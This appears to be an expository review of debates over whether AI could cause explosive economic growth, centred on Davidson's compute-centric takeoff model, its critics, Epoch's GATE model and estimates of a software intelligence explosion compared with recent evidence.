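Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, questioned whether an AI takeoff would show up in GWP. GDP counts the goods people consume and the equipment used to make them, but an AI system's own use of energy and maintenance would mostly count as an intermediate cost. Korinek imagined two islands that trade with each other, one human and one run by AI, where technology doubles every year. The humans sell oil to the AI island and buy wonderful services from it, but these services make up a small part of their spending, while energy becomes more expensive. Human GDP grows modestly, even though the AI economy almost doubles every year. Korinek considered this one of the central scenarios.

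Davidson later accepted that human and AI GDP should be separated, and thought AI GDP could plausibly keep growing at 30% for longer. The distinction matters to a funder worried about AI risk because GWP growth could stay ordinary while AI systems became extremely powerful.

Korinek also warned against extrapolating from long-run growth at all. Life on Earth stayed single-celled for billions of years and then grew quickly to the size of dinosaurs, and extending that trend would have predicted animals tall enough to reach the moon. He thought AI able to replace labour would be a structural break, so existing growth could not predict when it would arrive. Davidson agreed that all the growth models might leave out something important, and changed the report to make that clear. If Korinek is right, Roodman's dates cannot be used to predict when such AI will arrive, even if growth did accelerate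 for the reason Kremer proposed.

### The debate since 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu's review, which Open Philanthropy supported, considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and a preference for goods made by humans. They found none decisive and complained that many lacked numbers. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but cautioned against confidence in that estimate.

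Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation unlikely to prevent explosive growth, partly because of England's experience during the industrial revolution. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out anyway between the 1780s and 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, since large data centres are much harder to hide than a blueprint, but they expected AI to need less computing power over time.

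In the same year, Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, debated in *The Great Inflection?* what would follow from AI that could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that growth would then run for at least a decade at ten or more times its rate over the past century. Clancy put the chance at 10–20%.

Clancy explained how a century of automation could leave growth steady. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the remaining tasks. If those tasks also need 1% more work each year, because ideas get harder to find, the two effects cancel. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches 100%.

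Besiroglu expected automation to speed up because earlier machines automated small parts of production and required expensive changes elsewhere, while general AI could take over many tasks at once. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow it down. Crops need time to grow, drugs need trials, many professions need licences, and people like to see human musicians perform. He thought that no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but that together they probably would. The two disagreed largely about how quickly AI would spread through the economy, which growth theory cannot settle.

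Views had not converged by 2025. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrasted forecasts of more than 30% growth every year with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI would add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years. Korinek, Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson described a scenario between these extremes in *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025). In their scenario, AI raises productivity by 18% over ten years and adds one percentage point to annual growth, so output nearly doubles in 20 years.

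The bottleneck argument remained popular in 2026. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) bases it on another of Kremer's 1993 theories, partly inspired by the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The part of a process that is hardest to replace limits the whole process, so other limits would remain even if software were free.

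Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, instead asked how much growth would justify companies' spending. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. The spending implies a cumulative 5 to 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth by 2030, and expected long-term growth of about 7% a year. That would be very fast for a rich country, though far below 30%. These estimates are only of the growth needed to make the investment worthwhile, and investors may be wrong to expect it.

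### Looking for signs in the data

If explosive growth were close, signs of it should already be visible. Manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution had a noticeable effect on GDP. The economist William Nordhaus looked for similar signs in a 2021 paper, using American data up to about 2014. As Davidson summarises it, Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether information technology was leading to explosive growth, using measures such as productivity, wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. Five tests were negative. The other two showed movement towards explosive growth, but at a pace that would delay it until around 2100. Data for the information technology sector alone were slightly more favourable, but still did not suggest explosive growth within a few decades.

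These results made Davidson less confident of explosive growth by 2040, but hardly changed his view of its chances between 2050 and 2100. He did not know how much warning such measures would give, and Nordhaus's data ended before most of the recent progress in AI.

The AI boom has made growth figures harder to interpret. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that in the first three quarters of 2025, spending on data centres and other AI equipment gave American demand a large boost and GDP growth a smaller one. Such spending can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, so faster growth alone would not show that AI was replacing workers.

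In the 2023 debate, Clancy pointed out that a vast increase in the computing power used for AI over the previous decade had not sped up economic growth. This is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could replace most workers, because Davidson's argument does not predict a large acceleration before then. Korinek suggested looking for that change directly by checking whether the economy is moving towards increasing returns to the inputs it can accumulate. When he reviewed Davidson's report, he saw no clear sign in the data that technology had gradually become better at replacing labour.

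## 2023 to 2026: Davidson's takeoff model and the evidence since

Davidson's 2021 report left open how quickly AI might go from doing some of people's work to doing nearly all of it. Economic growth is a poor guide to this because GDP may miss much of what AI does, as Korinek had pointed out. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson therefore modelled AI capabilities directly and treated economic growth as one of their effects.

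Davidson built on Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" forecast, known as Bio Anchors. It uses the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train AI as capable as people, then estimates when a developer could afford that much. Bio Anchors assumes that algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates. Davidson describes his two main changes in a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his model, progress depends on research spending, through semi-endogenous growth models in which ideas get harder to find. AI also starts to speed up research well before it can do everything a researcher does.

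### Distance and speed

Davidson defined takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but Davidson estimated that such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

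The effective FLOP gap between the two milestones is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

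The evidence for this guess is thin. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train the language model GPT-3 as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. An estimate based on brain size gives about two. A 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120, and training a model ten times as large might take 100 times as much computation. Davidson called this "extrapolating heroically".

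Neither comparison involves tasks that employers pay for. The brain comparison also doesn't account for the possibility that AI is much better at some tasks than others, which would let it automate 20% of work long before it could do the rest. But it is hard to automate a fifth of a job that firms designed for one person. AI that can easily do so may therefore be close to doing the whole job.

The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run:

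effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. World spending on AI computation would then double about every three years, and the share going to the largest training run would triple each year until it reached a ceiling. Computation per dollar would also double about every three years at first, and software every 2.2 years. The software figure is based on a past doubling time of 2.5 years. Davidson knew most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years, but he assumed slower progress for general AI.

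In a simple version of the model, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later. At an average of 0.5, it takes eight years to grow by four orders of magnitude. A fuller simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, treats investment in more detail and adds bottlenecks, which lengthens takeoff to 12 years. Letting AI help with research and production then shortens it to five years.

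Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with different combinations of assumptions. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work lowered the median takeoff to three years. In the middle 80% of simulations, takeoff lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

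### What automation adds

The step from 12 years to five depends on how much partial automation raises output. In Davidson's model, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between

1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³.

Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human work. If AI also doubles the work done on its own tasks, output doubles. Developers can then run many more AI workers than there were people. This raises output by up to another factor of four before the remaining human tasks limit it, so the total increase is between twofold and eightfold. Automating 20% of tasks gives 1.25 to 1.95 times the output, and automating 75% gives 4 to 64 times.

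The exponent 3 comes from Davidson's estimate of how well one task can substitute for another. The general formula for the exponent is 1 + 1/(−*ρ*), where *ρ* measures the strength of the bottleneck, and Davidson used *ρ* = −0.5. If the bottleneck is stronger, with *ρ* = −1, the exponent is 2 and automating half of all tasks raises output at most fourfold.

The same formula applies to research. Better AI speeds up work on software and chips, which makes the next training run larger, and the AI trained in that run automates more research. The full model also includes physical limits. Davidson's "wild guess" was that world output would rise only about sixfold if AI did all cognitive work but there were no new machines or buildings.

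In the simulations, GWP, software and hardware all grow faster as full automation approaches. The table gives median doubling times, with GWP also converted to annual growth:

| Years before full automation | GWP doubling time | Annual GWP growth | Software doubling time | Doubling time of computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
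| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

In Davidson's model, world growth ten years before full automation is about the same as the 20th-century average, so ordinary growth is only weak evidence against a later takeoff. It would be stronger evidence against full automation within five years if the model's growth figures were realistic. Davidson thought they were too high because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, while *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives about ten years for firms to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to more than 95%. He also thought there was about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity.

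The full version of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, compares the predicted acceleration with Roodman's historical data. GWP has doubled five times since 1913, and no doubling took less than half as long as the one before. Davidson expected a couple of doublings during an AI takeoff to take only a third or a quarter as long as the ones before them.

The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors gives with the same training requirements. This date is very sensitive to those requirements. When Davidson lowered his median requirement from 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms to about 10^31, the median date moved to 2033 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a larger gap makes takeoff slower but full automation earlier, because useful AI arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research.

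All of this assumes smooth progress. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity, a single jump worth more than ten years of progress at earlier rates. He thought takeoff could last less than a year even without one.

### Objections to the model

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, called the evidence for the gap "hand-wavy considerations". In Davidson's own analysis, the size of the gap was the second most important assumption for takeoff speed, after the training requirements. Alexander counted 16 main parameters and 50 additional ones, each with a range of guesses. Changing them moved the dates a great deal, but he found it hard to remove the acceleration. He could do so by assuming that extra researchers hardly help, or that tasks AI cannot do delay nearly everything else. His experiments support a feedback loop better than a three-year takeoff.

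The model assumed that investors would recognize AI's potential in about 2034, which Alexander already considered "way too conservative" in 2023.

Trent Kannegieter gave five reasons to expect later dates in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*. One was that the formula for effective compute leaves out training data. He argued that AI-generated text could degrade the data on the internet, and copyright lawsuits could restrict access to the rest. Davidson had listed data among the model's limitations, but thought it could either speed up or slow down takeoff, depending on how quickly developers could get more. Kannegieter accepted that AI-generated data might help if it accurately reflected the real world.

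The review's most quantitative argument is about the parallelisation penalty, the efficiency lost when many researchers work at once. The model raises research input to a power, 0.7 by default, so doubling the researchers gives about 1.6 times the progress. Kannegieter argued for a much stronger penalty. With a power of 0.1, doubling the researchers gives only about 1.07 times the progress, and full automation moves from 2040 to 2045 under the best-guess settings. A commenter objected that an AI assistant could make each researcher twice as fast without adding any researchers. Another pointed out that AI systems can share what they learn almost instantly, so the penalty for human teams may not apply to them.

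Kannegieter also expected smaller GDP gains, which would leave less money for research, and estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would delay AI by 20 months. The remaining argument, that 2020-era methods could not produce reliable abstract reasoning, has become much less convincing as models have improved.

Computing power for experiments may be a more serious limit. AI researchers have to share the available chips when they test ideas, however many researchers there are. The Full Takeoff Model allows for this limit, but the limit's strength is uncertain. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs need less computing power, so researchers could do more with the same chips. This argument holds only if useful experiments do not also have to keep getting larger.

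### GATE and the software explosion

Davidson's model also sets investment by assumption instead of deriving it from what firms stand to gain, which Davidson called "a significant weakness". Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) is an attempt to fix this. Its three parts turn investment into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automation into economic output. An imaginary planner decides how much of the output to reinvest in AI to maximize people's consumption over time.

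GATE predicts very fast growth even from partial automation. Potlogea and Ho explain that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do roughly 50–70%. Growth is slower when the model includes uncertain investors, underinvestment in research and workers who cannot change jobs, but it still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

GATE's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while actual commitments were in the hundreds of billions. With its default settings, it predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. They could not fully explain the difference in investment. The reason may be that GATE leaves out important obstacles, which is a simpler explanation than an enormous mistake by investors, though that is also possible. Like Davidson's model, GATE has no term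 for data, and it does not model robotics or the slow spread of new technology.

Davidson instead studied an explosion that would need little from the wider economy. At the research organisation Forethought, he and Daniel Eth asked what would happen if AI automated all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Better software would supply more AI labour, which would improve software further. Progress would accelerate if doubling research effort more than doubled software efficiency. This is a simpler version of Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for the whole economy.

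Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated *r*, the number of software doublings from one doubling of effort, at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, which requires *r* to be above 1. They assumed that full automation would first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that *r* would then fall as software approached its physical limits. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

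This model starts with AI research fully automated, as it is at the end of the 2023 model, and excludes hardware growth and effects on GDP. Davidson and Houlden also assumed that effective compute was already growing about tenfold a year, much faster than at the start of the 2023 model. At that rate, it would cross Davidson's best-guess gap in four years without further acceleration, compared with eight in his simple 2023 model.

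Acceleration is more likely if AI improves hardware as well as software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone. The chance rises to 65% if AI also designs better chips and to 80% if it also helps make more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine feedback between research fields with the extra money that a growing economy can spend on research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Korinek, who had reviewed the 2021 report, was a co-author.

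In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that models like these make infinite capability too easy to reach. If capability *A* grows at a rate of *A* × log *A*, its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but *A* stays finite at every date. Capability can become infinite by some date only if the time AI takes to build its successor shrinks towards zero, which is difficult if training takes months. Ord also notes that these models describe an explosion in AI's efficiency, and therefore in the amount of AI labour, rather than in its intelligence.

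### Comparison with events

Software has improved much faster than Davidson assumed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which means it doubles every four to five months instead of Davidson's 2.5 years. At that rate, better algorithms alone would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in about five years, compared with 33 years at Davidson's rate.

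A doubling time of under five months falls between the values in the table for one and two years before full automation. This does not mean that full automation will arrive in 2027, because the model predicts that software progress will speed up from a slow start, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues may only mean that progress was never that slow. A fast rate of progress still shortens the forecast, but the rate would have to be rising to be a sign of the feedback loop.

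A single estimate of sixfold growth a year does not show whether the rate is rising. But AI companies report that AI speeds up their research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concludes from this that some version of the feedback loop already operates. These are the companies' own reports, and a modest speed-up may not keep growing.

How close AI is to the start of takeoff depends heavily on which of the two rates of software progress is used. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 operations to train with 2020 algorithms. Suppose, for example, that a training run in 2026 uses 10^26 operations. If algorithms had improved at his rate since 2020, that run would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^26 operations with 2020 algorithms, far below the threshold. If they had improved sixfold every year, it would be equivalent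 to about 5 × 10^30, and two more years at that rate would be enough to reach 10^32. A larger run would reach it sooner.

Nobody measures the 20% mark directly. The closest test may be the Remote Labor Index, in which Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025, but that score is too old to show what AI can do at the end of 2026. Even a newer score would be hard to compare with the 20% mark, because freelance projects have clear instructions and a finished product, while much office work depends on colleagues and knowledge of the firm. The test also does not weight tasks by their value across the economy or check whether there are enough chips to replace the people who do them.

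Davidson's own rough measure was AI revenue. He put it at $10–100 billion a year in 2023 and took this as a sign that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Revenue has the opposite fault of understating what AI can do, because it counts only the work that customers already pay AI to do. If firms take years to adopt a new system, AI could pass the 20% mark well before revenue reflected it.
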